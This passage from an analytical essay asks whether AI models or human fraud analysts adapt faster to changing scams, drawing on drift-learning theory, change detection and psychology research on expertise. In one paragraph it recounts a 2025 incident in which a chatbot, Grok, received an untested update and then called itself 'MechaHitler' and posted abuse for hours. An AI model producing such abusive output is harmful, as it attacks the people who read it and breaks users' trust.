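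There is decent evidence that attacks on computer systems are getting faster. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), puts the time between a software flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation at days, and expects AI to shorten it further. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, report that seven teams in a US government competition used AI to find 54 new flaws in four hours of computing. They warn that attacks could accelerate "beyond our individual and collective capability to handle".

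But more attacks, or faster ones, don't necessarily make experience outdated. The NCSC expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 mainly by improving existing techniques, with few new kinds of attack. If that is right, defenders who know the existing techniques have far more work to do, but most of what they know still applies.

Defenders can use AI as well. Schneier's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* notes that AI is getting better at both finding and patching flaws. In 2021, Schneier expected AI hacking to favour defence in the long run, because defenders could check new software or laws for loopholes before putting them into use. A bank could have asked an AI system to find ways around its £1,000 rule before introducing the rule, and the system might well have suggested asking for £900. This kind of defence needs no labels. Schneier worries about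 the transition, when attackers can search all the old rules that nobody has tested this way.

Schneier compares attackers with institutions, not AI defenders with human experts. So the conclusion that analysts fall behind while the bank's own AI keeps up is another inference, and it assumes the AI can move faster than the bank.

### Copying mistakes

Updating every copy of an AI system at once can spread mistakes as well as lessons. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects much faster progress, describes how the owners of a major social media site released an untested update to its built-in chatbot, Grok, in 2025. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The group uses this example to show that companies don't always wait for safety checks, but it also shows how a bad update can reach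 all of a system's users at once.

Suppose a bulletin is ambiguous and each reader has a 5% chance of misunderstanding it. If 100 analysts read it independently, about five will get it wrong, and the other 95 may notice. If one model reads it and passes its interpretation to 100 copies, there is a 95% chance that none is wrong and a 5% chance that all are. The average number of mistaken readers is the same, but the model's failure is much worse when it happens, because no copy has a different interpretation that might reveal the mistake. The copies also share weaknesses, so a gang that finds a way past one can get past them all.

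One reply is that corrections spread as fast as mistakes. A bank can restore a saved version of yesterday's model in minutes, which it can't do with a misinformed analyst. In the Nobel interview, Hinton makes a related point about bias, that researchers can freeze a model's weights and measure its behaviour, while people who know they are being measured may behave differently. A bank could also try each update on a few copies first. These replies work well for mistakes that show up quickly, but if a fraud label takes eight weeks to arrive, a faulty update may pass the trial and then run on every copy for two months.

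### The institution's pace

Someone has to approve an update before it affects any decisions. US Federal Reserve governor Barr (2025) says in a speech, *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, that fraudsters can try many approaches and lose little when one fails, whereas a company loses a great deal from a single failure. The company therefore has to review and test its defences and "will thus be slower". Harvard Magazine (2023) reports Schneier's view that software companies can rapidly release new code to fix a flaw, while human systems change much more slowly. Barr's point is that a bank's new code has to go through those human systems.

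The online essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, one of several replies from critics of Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that "slowness of institutional adoption tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". That is a good reply to someone who infers from slow adoption that AI is weak, but a bank still has to wait for approval before it can use a retrained model.

The AI Futures Project argues that people often use AI without their institution's approval. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and it expects the most aggressive adopters to set the pace. An analyst could likewise paste a strange complaint into a chatbot without asking anyone. But replacing the model that scores every payment requires approval, so unofficial use speeds up the adoption of AI for advising people more than for automated decisions.

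*Lab vs. Life* adds that nimble or rule-breaking firms might outcompete cautious ones, so an industry could adapt even if its slow firms never sped up. In Patel's automated firm, copies of the chief executive replace the middle managers, which would remove much of the internal delay. But Patel warns that a very large firm's internal planning can drift from market realities, so the firm still needs the slower feedback of profit and loss to learn whether its decisions were right.

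### Experts who use AI

Most of this argument compares AI with unaided people, but many experts already use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true by definition, since it counts every improvement in AI as an improvement in the people using it. The essay gives the example of chess, where Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer after losing to Deep Blue in 1997. For years, such teams were said to beat the best computers, but the essay says the human had become useless by about 2013.

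Chess shows that a human partner can stop adding anything to an AI, but the rules of chess haven't changed, so it is weak evidence about what a partner adds when rules do change. An analyst who phones a customer and learns about a new scam may add little in an ordinary week but a lot in the first week of that scam. A fair test would compare the expert alone, the AI alone and the two together. If the pair recovers from a change no faster than the AI alone, the expert isn't helping with change, however well the pair performs.

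### What evidence can settle

Much of this dispute concerns AI systems that don't exist yet, but three of the disagreements are about things that researchers can measure now.

The speed of adaptation depends partly on how many new cases each side needs. In response to Narayanan and Kapoor's self-driving example, the AI Futures Project notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the slow progress of self-driving cars probably reflects how much data current AI needs, which could improve. Those teenagers have also had sixteen years to learn how objects and people move. Researchers should count both cases and days, because the side that needs more cases can still recover in fewer days. A model that needs 2,000 examples and gets 500 a day recovers in four days, while an analyst who needs 20 and gets two a day takes ten.

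People and AI may also differ in how readily they drop old habits. Gigerenzer's argument implies that complex models hold on to outdated detail. The reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton also thinks that AI has to keep updating, because the world is far more complex than any system's model of it. But Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his view that "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, is "totally curable". A learner can err by keeping a rule that has stopped working or by losing one that still works. An experiment could reverse one familiar pattern, leave the others alone, and count both kinds of error in people and in models.

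The last is how long an update takes to reach decisions. OpenAI's "instantly" and Barr's "slower" are compatible, because OpenAI is describing a model that has already been given a rule and Barr is describing a company. A bank could use its own records to find out whether its analysts or its model adapted faster, by checking when it first had reliable information about a scam, when the analysts began to stop those payments, and when the model did.

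## How much fresh evidence each learner needs

The environment changes while a learner is collecting the cases it needs, so the first cases have started to go out of date by the time the last ones arrive. The learner therefore has to decide how far back to look. Computer scientists have studied that decision since the early 1990s, and their results lead to a short formula that applies to both analysts and models.

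### Too few cases, or too many old ones

Suppose a learner judges new payments using its latest $n$ labelled cases. It will overfit if $n$ is small, but if $n$ is large, the oldest cases come from an environment that no longer exists. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) describes this as a tension between "remembering" and "forgetting".

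The number of cases a learner needs depends on its complexity, $d$. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that the learner could fit however they were labelled yes or no. An analyst who flags every payment above some threshold, and can choose only the threshold, has $d = 1$, because no single threshold would flag a £500 payment and pass an £800 one. A higher $d$, like extra parameters, raises the risk of overfitting, and with $n$ cases the resulting error is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$.

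How old is too old depends on the environment. Let the learner receive $\lambda$ labels a day, and let the environment drift by $\delta$ a day, so that the right answer changes on at most a share $\delta$ of cases from one day to the next. The oldest of the $n$ cases is $n/\lambda$ days old and can add up to $\delta n/\lambda$ to the error. With constants dropped,

$$\text{error}(n) = \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} + \frac{\delta n}{\lambda}.$$

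This is the error over and above that of the best rule the learner could have used, which makes mistakes too. The first term falls as $n$ grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of cases:

$$-\frac{\sqrt d}{2\,n^{3/2}} + \frac{\delta}{\lambda} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n^{*} = \left(\frac{\sqrt d\,\lambda}{2\delta}\right)^{2/3}.$$

At $n^{*}$ the second term is exactly half the first, so the least error is

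$$1.5\sqrt{\frac{d}{n^{*}}} = 1.5\left(\frac{2d\delta}{\lambda}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The ratio $d/\lambda$ is the number of days a learner takes to collect $d$ labels. Two learners in the same environment face the same drift rate $\delta$, so the one with the lower ratio has the lower error. Faster drift multiplies both errors by the same factor, so it can't change which is lower. If this formula is roughly right, the speed of drift alone favours neither people nor AI.

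Because of the cube root, halving the error also takes eight times as many labels a day. The result doesn't depend on how much past data the learner has. *Time and the Value of Data* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about companies that hoard data. It proves, for a standard statistical method, that even an infinite amount of old data can be only as useful as a limited amount of current data. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-2 on Reddit posts from different periods, and found that after about seven years, 100 MB of text was as useful for predicting the next word as 50 MB of current text. Data on fraud surely becomes outdated faster than this, since fraud patterns change more quickly than English.

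### What the theorems assume

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give the same sum of two errors, with drift measured per case, which is $\delta/\lambda$ here. They also prove that for any algorithm, some pattern of drift causes an error at least this large, up to a constant factor. An algorithm can do better only by exploiting something particular about how the environment changes.

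The cube root depends on noisy labels. *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994) studies the case in which every label is correct. The learner answers one question at a time and then hears the right answer, while the world changes between questions. The paper's algorithm uses only the latest answers and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. To keep the chance of a mistake at $\varepsilon$, it can tolerate a drift of about $\varepsilon^2/d$ between questions, up to a logarithmic factor. For two common families of rules, no algorithm can do much better. The error is therefore about $\sqrt{d\delta/\lambda}$. Clean labels help a lot, because four times as many are enough to halve the error, but the comparison between AI and human experts still depends on $d/\lambda$.

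Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, limit the total change over $T$ periods to a budget $V$. For one broad class of problems, the lowest achievable total loss is about $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, or $(V/T)^{1/3}$ per period, which is again the cube root of the average drift. In their later paper, the learner chooses among $K$ options and sees only the chosen option's result, much as a bank rarely learns whether a payment it blocked was legitimate. The loss per period is then about $(KV/T)^{1/3}$, with $K$ in place of $d$. The cube root also appears in recent work, including *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026), which deals with straight-line rules and noisy labels.

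Some of the assumptions fit a fraud desk badly. Mazzetto and Upfal assume independent cases. A gang that phones 50 customers with one script produces 50 cases, but they are close copies, so the useful $\lambda$ may be much lower than the number of complaints. The $\delta n/\lambda$ term is also based on the assumption that change accumulates. Mazzetto and Upfal construct an environment in which the right answers for two small groups of cases keep flipping. It changes at every step but never moves far from its current state, so a learner can safely use the whole history. A gift-card scam that comes and goes is a bit like this.

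### An analyst and a model

In this example, $\delta = 0.001$, so a rule nobody updates gets worse by up to a tenth of a percentage point a day. All the numbers in the example are invented. On routine cases, an analyst with $d = 5$ gets 20 labels a day and a model with $d = 2{,}000$ gets 50,000. When a new scam appears, most labels have nothing to do with it, so the analyst gets only one useful label a day and the model gets 50. The last two rows of the table add other ways to learn the new scam.

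| Learner | $d$ | $\lambda$ | $d/\lambda$ (days) | Best window (days) | Least error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst, routine cases | 5 | 20 | 0.25 | 40 | 0.119 |
| Model, routine cases | 2,000 | 50,000 | 0.04 | 22 | 0.065 |
| Analyst, new scam | 5 | 1 | 5 | 108 | 0.323 |
| Model, new scam | 2,000 | 50 | 40 | 215 | 0.646 |
| Model learning from context, new scam | 10 | 50 | 0.2 | 37 | 0.111 |
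| 50 analysts pooling cases at once, new scam | 5 | 50 | 0.1 | 29 | 0.088 |

The model has about half the analyst's error on routine cases and twice the analyst's error on the new scam. Drift is equally fast in both settings, but the order reverses because the model gets 1,000 times fewer useful labels on the new scam, while the analyst gets only 20 times fewer. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no cases wrong, so the model's 0.646 on the new scam means only that the theory offers no guarantee for the model there.

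These errors also take months to reach. The analyst's best window for the new scam is 108 days, and by then the scam is no longer new. After two weeks, the analyst has 14 cases and an error of about 0.61, compared with 0.10 for the pooled analysts and 0.13 for the context model.

The context model does well because its $d$ is only 10. A large network could behave like such a simple learner if its earlier training left it little to learn from the new cases. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) describes a system along these lines for data in tables. Trained on artificial datasets whose underlying causes shift over time, the system takes a whole new dataset as input and makes predictions without retraining. Whether language models learn from so few cases needs to be tested. The limited space in a context also matters, because the context model does best with a window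 of about 1,800 cases. If only 200 fit, its error rises to 0.228, which is still better than the lone analyst's.

The analyst's $d = 5$ may be too low. In *Human Rademacher Complexity*, Zhu, Rogers and Gibson measured how easily students fit random labels. Each student spent three minutes studying a list of words or shapes marked A or B at random, did some sums, then tried to sort the same items again. With five items, nine in ten students offered a rule, even though the labels were random. One decided that the marks depended on whether a word contained the letter T. For lists of ten or more, students fitted random labels better with words than with unfamiliar shapes, and the researchers suspect that richer knowledge gives people more material for spurious explanations. An analyst with ten years in the job knows a lot about payments, so could have the same problem. Their measure isn't the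 VC dimension, so it can't give a better value of $d$. In the example, though, the lone analyst stays ahead of the ordinary model on the new scam at any $d$ below 40.

The comparison's bigger weakness is that it leaves out how good each learner's best possible rule is. It measures each error relative to that rule, and a model with $d = 2{,}000$ probably has a better one than an analyst with $d = 5$. It also leaves out constants, which matter because Mazzetto and Upfal's proof contains a factor of 21 and most of the gaps in the table are a factor of two or three. The formula is much better at showing what would reverse a ranking than at predicting anyone's error rate.

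It also gives the best window for every learner, but that window depends on $\delta$, which nobody at the bank knows. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm doesn't need $\delta$. It starts with the latest case and keeps doubling the window, each time comparing the latest $r$ cases with the latest $2r$. It stops when the two differ by more than chance would explain, and its error is then nearly as low as if it had been given the drift in advance.

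Forgetting too slowly raises the model's error more than the analyst's. If both give equal weight to everything from the past year, the analyst's error on routine cases rises from 0.119 to 0.391 and the model's from 0.065 to 0.375. Old data now causes nearly all of the error for both, so the model's 18 million labels barely help it.

### Late labels

If labels arrive $L$ days late, every case in the window is $L$ days older, which adds $\delta L$ to the error. This increase doesn't depend on $n$, so the best window stays the same size. An eight-week delay adds 0.056 to both errors, raising the analyst's to 0.175 and the model's to 0.121 on routine cases. Measured label delays in fraud detection are often at least that long.

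Delaying the analyst and the model equally leaves the gap between them unchanged, but a longer delay for the model can close it. If the analyst phones customers and gets answers the same day while the model waits eight weeks, the analyst's error is 0.119 and the model's is 0.121, even though the model receives 2,500 times as many labels.

Faster drift favours the learner that gets labels sooner. If $\delta$ rises eightfold, the errors without delay only double, to 0.238 and 0.129, but each day of delay adds eight times as much error. Getting labels 14 days sooner is then enough to cancel the model's lead, compared with 54 days before.

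### Pooling, and how long it takes

Fifty analysts who share their cases immediately have the same flow as the model, 50 a day, and a lower $d$ than even the context model. In the example, they learn the new scam best. If sharing takes $P$ days, it adds $\delta P$ to their error but doesn't change the context model's. Their error without a delay is 0.088, about 0.023 lower than the context model's 0.111, so they lose their advantage if sharing takes more than about 23 days. If drift is eight times as fast, the limit is less than six days.

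Slow sharing is still much better than none. A bulletin that pools everyone's cases with a 90-day lag would leave the analysts with an error of 0.178, compared with 0.323 if each learned alone. This assumes analysts can absorb 50 cases a day from colleagues, although in the routine example each learns from 20. In practice they would read summaries, which leave things out.

It also assumes that they are all seeing the same scam. Dorn, Vishovan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Drift*, study a server that learns from many sources, each with its own flow of data, noise and speed of drift. For a single source, their bound grows as the cube root of noise times drift divided by flow, much like the formula above. With several sources, one shared window works badly, because a short one throws away good history from the stable sources and a long one keeps stale history from the fast-changing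 ones. In a test on temperature data, separate windows cut the error above the optimum by about half compared with a shared one, though the benefit shrinks when all the sources change at similar speeds. A bank whose branches face different gangs would have the same problem if it pooled everything into one file. The paper's bound also includes a term for communication delay, equal to drift times delay apart from a constant, which is the $\delta P$ above.

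### When the change is sudden

All this describes steady drift. A small daily $\delta$ can't describe a refund law that changes many right answers overnight. Besbes and colleagues' budget allows for such shocks. A budget of 0.365 a year covers either a drift of 0.001 every day or a single jump of 0.365, with the same bound on the year's total loss. But the bound doesn't give the recovery time after the jump.

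A window chosen for steady drift puts the learner at a disadvantage after a jump. Prati and de Faria point out that a sliding window keeps nothing older than its last $W$ cases. But until $W$ new cases have arrived, it still contains some from before the jump. In the routine example, replacing those takes the analyst 40 days and the model 22. A smaller window clears sooner but gives the learner fewer cases to learn from. In a test reported in *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026), anomaly-detection software with a window of 2,000 cases adapted more slowly after a drift than with a window of 100, but ended up more accurate.

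A better plan is to detect the jump and drop the old cases at once. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) proposes testing whether the newest data differ harmfully from the older data, and pooling the two only if they don't. The method in *Online Learning for Autoregressive Multilayer Stochastic Block Models under Stationarity and Non-Stationarity* (2026) shortens its window after an abrupt change and lengthens it again when conditions are stable.

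Noticing takes evidence too. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, review the theory. If $\alpha$ is the rate of false alarms per case that the learner will accept, then for small $\alpha$ the average delay before detection, in the worst case, is at least about

$$\frac{|\ln \alpha|}{D} \text{ cases},$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how strongly a typical new case points to the new pattern over the old one. In one of their examples, a small shift takes 60 observations to detect, which is two months at one a day and one second at 60 a second.

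Suppose the fraud rate in one type of payment jumps from 1% to 10%, which makes $D$ about 0.14, and the bank accepts one false alarm a year. An analyst who gets one label a day needs about 41 labels, which takes 41 days. A model or a team that gets 50 a day needs about 68, because it has more chances to raise a false alarm, but it gets them in about a day and a half. Any delay in receiving labels adds to these times. Complexity doesn't appear in this formula, so the model's large $d$ doesn't slow detection. Allowing a hundredth as many false alarms adds only about 32 cases, and *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) finds that the delay grows in a similar logarithmic way when the limit applies to a whole monitoring period. But the basic theory assumes that the new pattern is known in advance, which isn't true of a scam that nobody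 has seen before.

After detection comes relearning. A learner that starts again from nothing has an error of $\sqrt{d/(\lambda t)}$ after $t$ days, ignoring further drift, so it gets down to an error of $e$ in

$$t = \frac{d}{\lambda e^2} \text{ days}.$$

The ratio $d/\lambda$ appears here again. To reach an error of $e = 0.2$, the pooled analysts need two and a half days, the context model five days and the ordinary model 1,000 days. The lone analyst would need 125 days, and with drift of 0.001 a day would never reach it, because the lone analyst's least error in the table at that drift is 0.323.

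Few learners start from nothing, though, and prior knowledge can change these figures far more than a better flow of labels can. A learner that only has to recognise which of $N$ known patterns has appeared has a $d$ of at most $\log_2 N$. If the bank keeps 32 versions of its model, each fitted to a different past scam, choosing among them has a $d$ of at most 5, the same as the analyst's. With 50 cases a day, the least error falls from 0.646 to 0.088 if one of the 32 versions fits the current scam. A veteran who has seen many scams has the same advantage under the same condition.

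A system trained on one kind of change can still recover from another. *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (2026) describes a system trained only on gradual changes in how its data were corrupted. The researchers then changed the corruption abruptly and gave the system 15 labelled cases at each of 40 updates, or 600 in total. By the end, its error was about 58% lower than just after the abrupt change. The bank's model would collect 600 labels in 12 days, while the lone analyst would need 600 days.

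## How human experts and their organisations adjust to change

The window formula gives the best rate for discarding old cases, but people don't calculate it. Psychologists have measured how fast people stop relying on outdated experience, mostly by having students play simple games. There is less evidence on experienced professionals, and much of the research on organisations consists of computer simulations.

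### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgment, and Gary Klein for studying professionals whose judgment worked. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had enough practice and prompt feedback to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a similar consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists, but only under conditions that researchers can specify.

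A change in the environment can make some of the regularities an expert has learned false before any feedback on the new ones arrives. The expert may still feel just as sure as before.

The psychologists Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer draw a related distinction between the setting in which people acquire information and the setting in which they use it. The two match in a "kind" learning environment but not in a "wicked" one. Brooker (2019) applies this distinction to engineering in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*. The safe-account scam turned a fairly kind environment into a wicked one. An environment can also be wicked without changing, as when a bank learns only from the payments it let through.

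### People learn faster when outcomes become volatile

A common model of learning from experience is

$$v_{\text{new}} = v_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(o - v_{\text{old}}),$$

where $v$ is what the person expects, $o$ is the latest outcome and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. At $\alpha = 0.1$, closing half the gap between an old expectation and a new reality takes seven outcomes. At $\alpha = 0.3$ it takes two. A high learning rate therefore works like a short window, and a good learner should raise it when the environment starts to change quickly.

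Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007), tested whether people adjust how fast they learn when their environment becomes more changeable. Eighteen people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, only one of which was correct each time. In a stable phase of 120 choices, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 choices, the odds switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 choices. Half the participants did the volatile phase first. Learning rates were higher in the volatile phase, and on average they were within one standard error of those of an ideal statistical learner doing the same task. When another 18 people did a shorter version in a brain scanner, the difference in learning rates was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

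Many later experiments have found the same response to volatility. Noise should make people learn more slowly, but they adjust to it less well. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* varied volatility and noise separately, and degraded an ideal statistical learner until it made the same apparent mistakes as the participants. This suggests that people respond sensibly to rough estimates of volatility and noise, and sometimes mistake noise for change.

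### Watching the signal and neglecting the system

People who know exactly how noisy and how changeable their environment is still misjudge change. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, showed students a series of red and blue balls. The computer began by drawing from a mostly red urn, and before each draw it might switch permanently to a mostly blue one. The students knew the chance of a switch, $q$, and how much the urns differed. Let $d$ be how many times likelier a blue ball is from the blue urn than from the red one. If the first two balls are both blue, the odds that the switch has happened are

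$$\frac{q\,d^2 + (1-q)\,q\,d}{(1-q)^2}.$$

The terms in the numerator cover a switch before the first ball and a switch between the first and second balls. In the most stable and noisiest environment in the experiment, with $q = 0.02$ and $d = 1.5$, the probability of a switch is 7%. In the least stable and most precise environment, with $q = 0.20$ and $d = 9$, it is 96%. Someone who estimates 60% in both cases overreacts in the stable environment and underreacts in the unstable one.

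Massey and Wu call this pattern system neglect, because people pay attention mainly to the signal in front of them and too little to the system that produced it. In one experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of each ball before seeing it. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 69% for an ideal statistical learner, and changed their predictions 42% more often than it did. The ideal learner predicts blue once a switch is more likely than not. On average, the students first predicted blue when the chance of a switch was 11% in the most stable and noisiest environment, and 90% in the least stable and most precise one.

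In an earlier experiment, 40 students estimated the probability of a switch after each ball. Underreaction was more common overall, but it was again worst where signals were precise and change was frequent. Random mistakes can produce a similar pattern, because a person whose correct answer is close to 100% can only err downwards. Massey and Wu therefore gave 32 more students sequences whose correct answers were all near 40%, 50% or 60%. For 29 of the 32, most comparisons between environments still went in the predicted direction.

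Practice helps people detect change less than one might hope. In the original experiments the environment changed after every sequence, so participants had little time to get used to it. Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, gave 240 students 20 sequences each from a single environment, and after every sequence told them whether and when the switch had happened. The students earned about 15% less than they would have with perfect statistical reasoning. Only 131 of them, barely more than half, showed any upward trend in earnings, and the pattern of over- and underreaction persisted in the last four sequences. Students did learn in some environments with precise signals. Learning was related to how consistent the feedback was, meaning whether the best response to one sequence also worked on others. This fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions, and suggests that living through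 many changes teaches people to handle the next one only if the changes have something in common.

System neglect also appears in a task closer to ordinary business. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand forecasting behavior*, had people forecast demand for a product from its past sales. Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*, repeated two of the conditions with 135 students in Texas and 139 in Michigan. In both conditions, sales vary randomly from one period to the next. In the stable condition, the underlying level of sales never changes, so a forecaster who knows that level should ignore every surprise. In the unstable condition, the underlying level also changes, by much more than the random variation. The table gives the share of each surprise that forecasters built into their next forecast.

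| Condition | Ideal share | Original study | Texas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable level | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Moving level | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The replications came somewhat closer to the ideal, but the errors went in the same direction. These errors matter more in the stable condition. If forecasters follow the learning-rate equation above exactly, with the original study's shares, their mean squared error is about 24% above the minimum in the stable condition and only about 7% above it in the unstable one. Someone who corrects 70% of a gap each period has closed 91% of it after two periods, whereas someone who reacts to noise in a stable environment keeps adding error to their forecasts. Kremer and colleagues likewise found that the bias did more harm in stable environments.

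That result weakens the argument that system neglect makes change especially bad for people. People respond too weakly when the evidence of change is clear, but they lose more in quiet periods by reacting to changes that haven't happened. The cause is also less settled than the pattern. Wang, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, reproduced the pattern in people in a brain scanner, and the journal's assessment notes that other mechanisms could explain it. For example, participants might adjust each environment's stated figures towards the average of all the environments they have met. That would be a mistake in the laboratory, where the figures are exact, but fairly sensible at a bank, where nobody knows the real chance that a new scam has started.

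### Experts under new rules

Students in these experiments had no old expertise to unlearn. Frensch and Sternberg (1989), in *Expertise and Intelligent Thinking*, had expert and novice bridge players play against a computer, then altered the game. Both groups soon coped with superficial changes, such as new names for the suits. A deeper change affected the experts more. In bridge, the winner of one round plays the first card of the next, and much of an expert's planning depends on this. When the researchers instead let whoever had played the lowest card start the next round, the experts' play initially suffered more than the novices', but it recovered with further play.

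The usual explanation is that experts rely on the deep structure of the game and novices hardly use it, so novices have little to lose. This is good evidence that expertise makes the initial loss larger, but not that novices become the better players, because an expert can lose more and still be ahead. A fraud analyst would probably adjust to a redesigned screen in an afternoon. The safe-account scam is more like the new rule for leading, because it reverses what a familiar device implies.

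Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the Trade-off Between Expertise and Flexibility*, calls this problem cognitive entrenchment, meaning that the mental frameworks people use for their field are highly stable. Entrenched experts get stuck on familiar solutions, adapt poorly and come up with fewer new ideas. Dane proposes that experts become less entrenched if their field keeps changing, or if they pay attention to things outside it. If so, bridge players are close to a worst case, because the rules of bridge had not changed during their careers. Fraud analysts, whose opponents change tactics all the time, should be more flexible. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test these proposals.

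The best evidence against a simple trade-off between expertise and flexibility comes from chess. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, gave players positions with a familiar winning method and a shorter, less familiar one. The familiar method stopped many experts from finding the better one, and their performance fell to roughly the level of players three standard deviations weaker. But the effect was smaller in stronger experts, which gives employers less reason to expect this flexibility from staff who are good but not outstanding. The rules stayed the same, so the experiment tested only whether experts can set aside a habit, which is one part of adapting to change.

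### Years of experience in changing fields

Medicine is a useful test because recommended treatments change and doctors practise for decades. *Systematic Review: The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) covers 62 evaluations that related doctors' years in practice or age to their knowledge or the quality of their care. In 32 of them, performance got worse with experience on every outcome measured, and in another 13 it got worse on some outcomes. Only two found that performance improved on any outcome without a later decline.

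Most of these studies compare older doctors with younger ones at a single time. Older doctors had different training and may treat different patients. Many of the studies also measured whether doctors followed current guidelines, and doctors trained before those guidelines existed would do worst on that measure. The studies may well be strong evidence that human expertise goes stale, but these limits make that less certain.

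A later study, *Physician Age and Outcomes in Elderly Patients in Hospital in the US* (Tsugawa et al., 2017), instead compared death rates among older patients treated by general hospital doctors of different ages. After adjustment, 10.8% of patients died within 30 days if their doctor was under 40, and 12.1% if the doctor was 60 or over. Among doctors who treated large numbers of patients, age made no difference. We would expect this from the ratio $d/\lambda$, since a doctor with more cases gets more fresh evidence. It could also mean that healthier or more capable older doctors keep heavier workloads. Years since training therefore seem a poor measure of how outdated a person is unless we also know how many cases that person has seen recently.

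Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, used online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly the skills required in each occupation changed. In their model, the value of experience depends on how quickly workers learn on the job and how quickly what they already know becomes obsolete. Pay rose less with experience in occupations that changed quickly. Graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering started with a large pay advantage, but it shrank quickly, and many moved into slower-changing occupations as they got older.

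Pay measures skill only indirectly, so flatter pay doesn't mean that experienced workers got worse. They may have kept improving while new graduates arrived already knowing the latest tools, in which case firms adapted partly by hiring. The occupations in the study also changed over years, so it provides little evidence about recovery from a scam that lasts two months.

### Turnover and the shared code

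Hiring helps an organisation only if what newcomers know reaches everyone else. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) simulates how this happens. The simulated organisation has 50 members and a "code", its shared stock of rules and accepted beliefs. Reality is represented by 30 statements, each either true or false. In every period, members who disagree with a belief in the code may adopt it. The code also moves towards the majority view of the members whose beliefs are more accurate than the code's.

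In a stable world, the organisation ended up knowing most when the code adapted quickly to the members' beliefs but the members adopted the code slowly. Slow learning is a disadvantage for each individual, because the code is usually more accurate than the average member. But the code can improve only by drawing on people who disagree with it. If newcomers adopt it at once, everybody soon believes the same things, including the same false things, and improvement stops.

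Then March let reality change, with each fact having a 2% chance of reversing in every period. An organisation without turnover did badly. Once its members all agree, nobody is left to correct the code. If a share $s_0$ of the shared beliefs is right at that point, the expected share $t$ periods later is

$$s_t = 0.5 + (s_0 - 0.5)(1 - 2 \times 0.02)^t.$$

An organisation that started with 90% of its beliefs correct was down to 70% after 17 periods and kept sliding towards 50%, the level expected from guessing. Moderate turnover prevented this decline. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some happened to be right where the organisation's beliefs had become wrong. Very high turnover hurt too, because members left before they had learned much.

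The simulation identifies which members' beliefs are more accurate than the code's, a large advantage that real organisations lack. A bank would have to work this out from results. With an eight-week label delay, the analysts who look best are those who were right about the scam of two months ago, and a code that copies them moves towards the old pattern. The simulated members also never observe reality directly, whereas an analyst can phone a customer. March's model is therefore useful for explaining why an organisation whose members agree can become outdated, but not much use for estimating how long a real one takes to recover.

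Written rules and training also spread a change quickly but reduce disagreement. The bank's £1,000 limit reached every analyst on the day it took effect, but an analyst who follows it mechanically won't notice a run of £900 payments. The bank could let a few analysts depart from the rule and record what they find, which would preserve some disagreement without losing the rule's speed. Disagreement matters less when a company retrains content moderators on a policy it wrote itself.

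### When exploring more is the wrong response

March distinguishes exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the use of what already works. Posen and Levinthal (2012), in *Chasing a Moving Target*, argue that an organisation often should not explore more when its environment changes, because change shortens the useful life of whatever it discovers.

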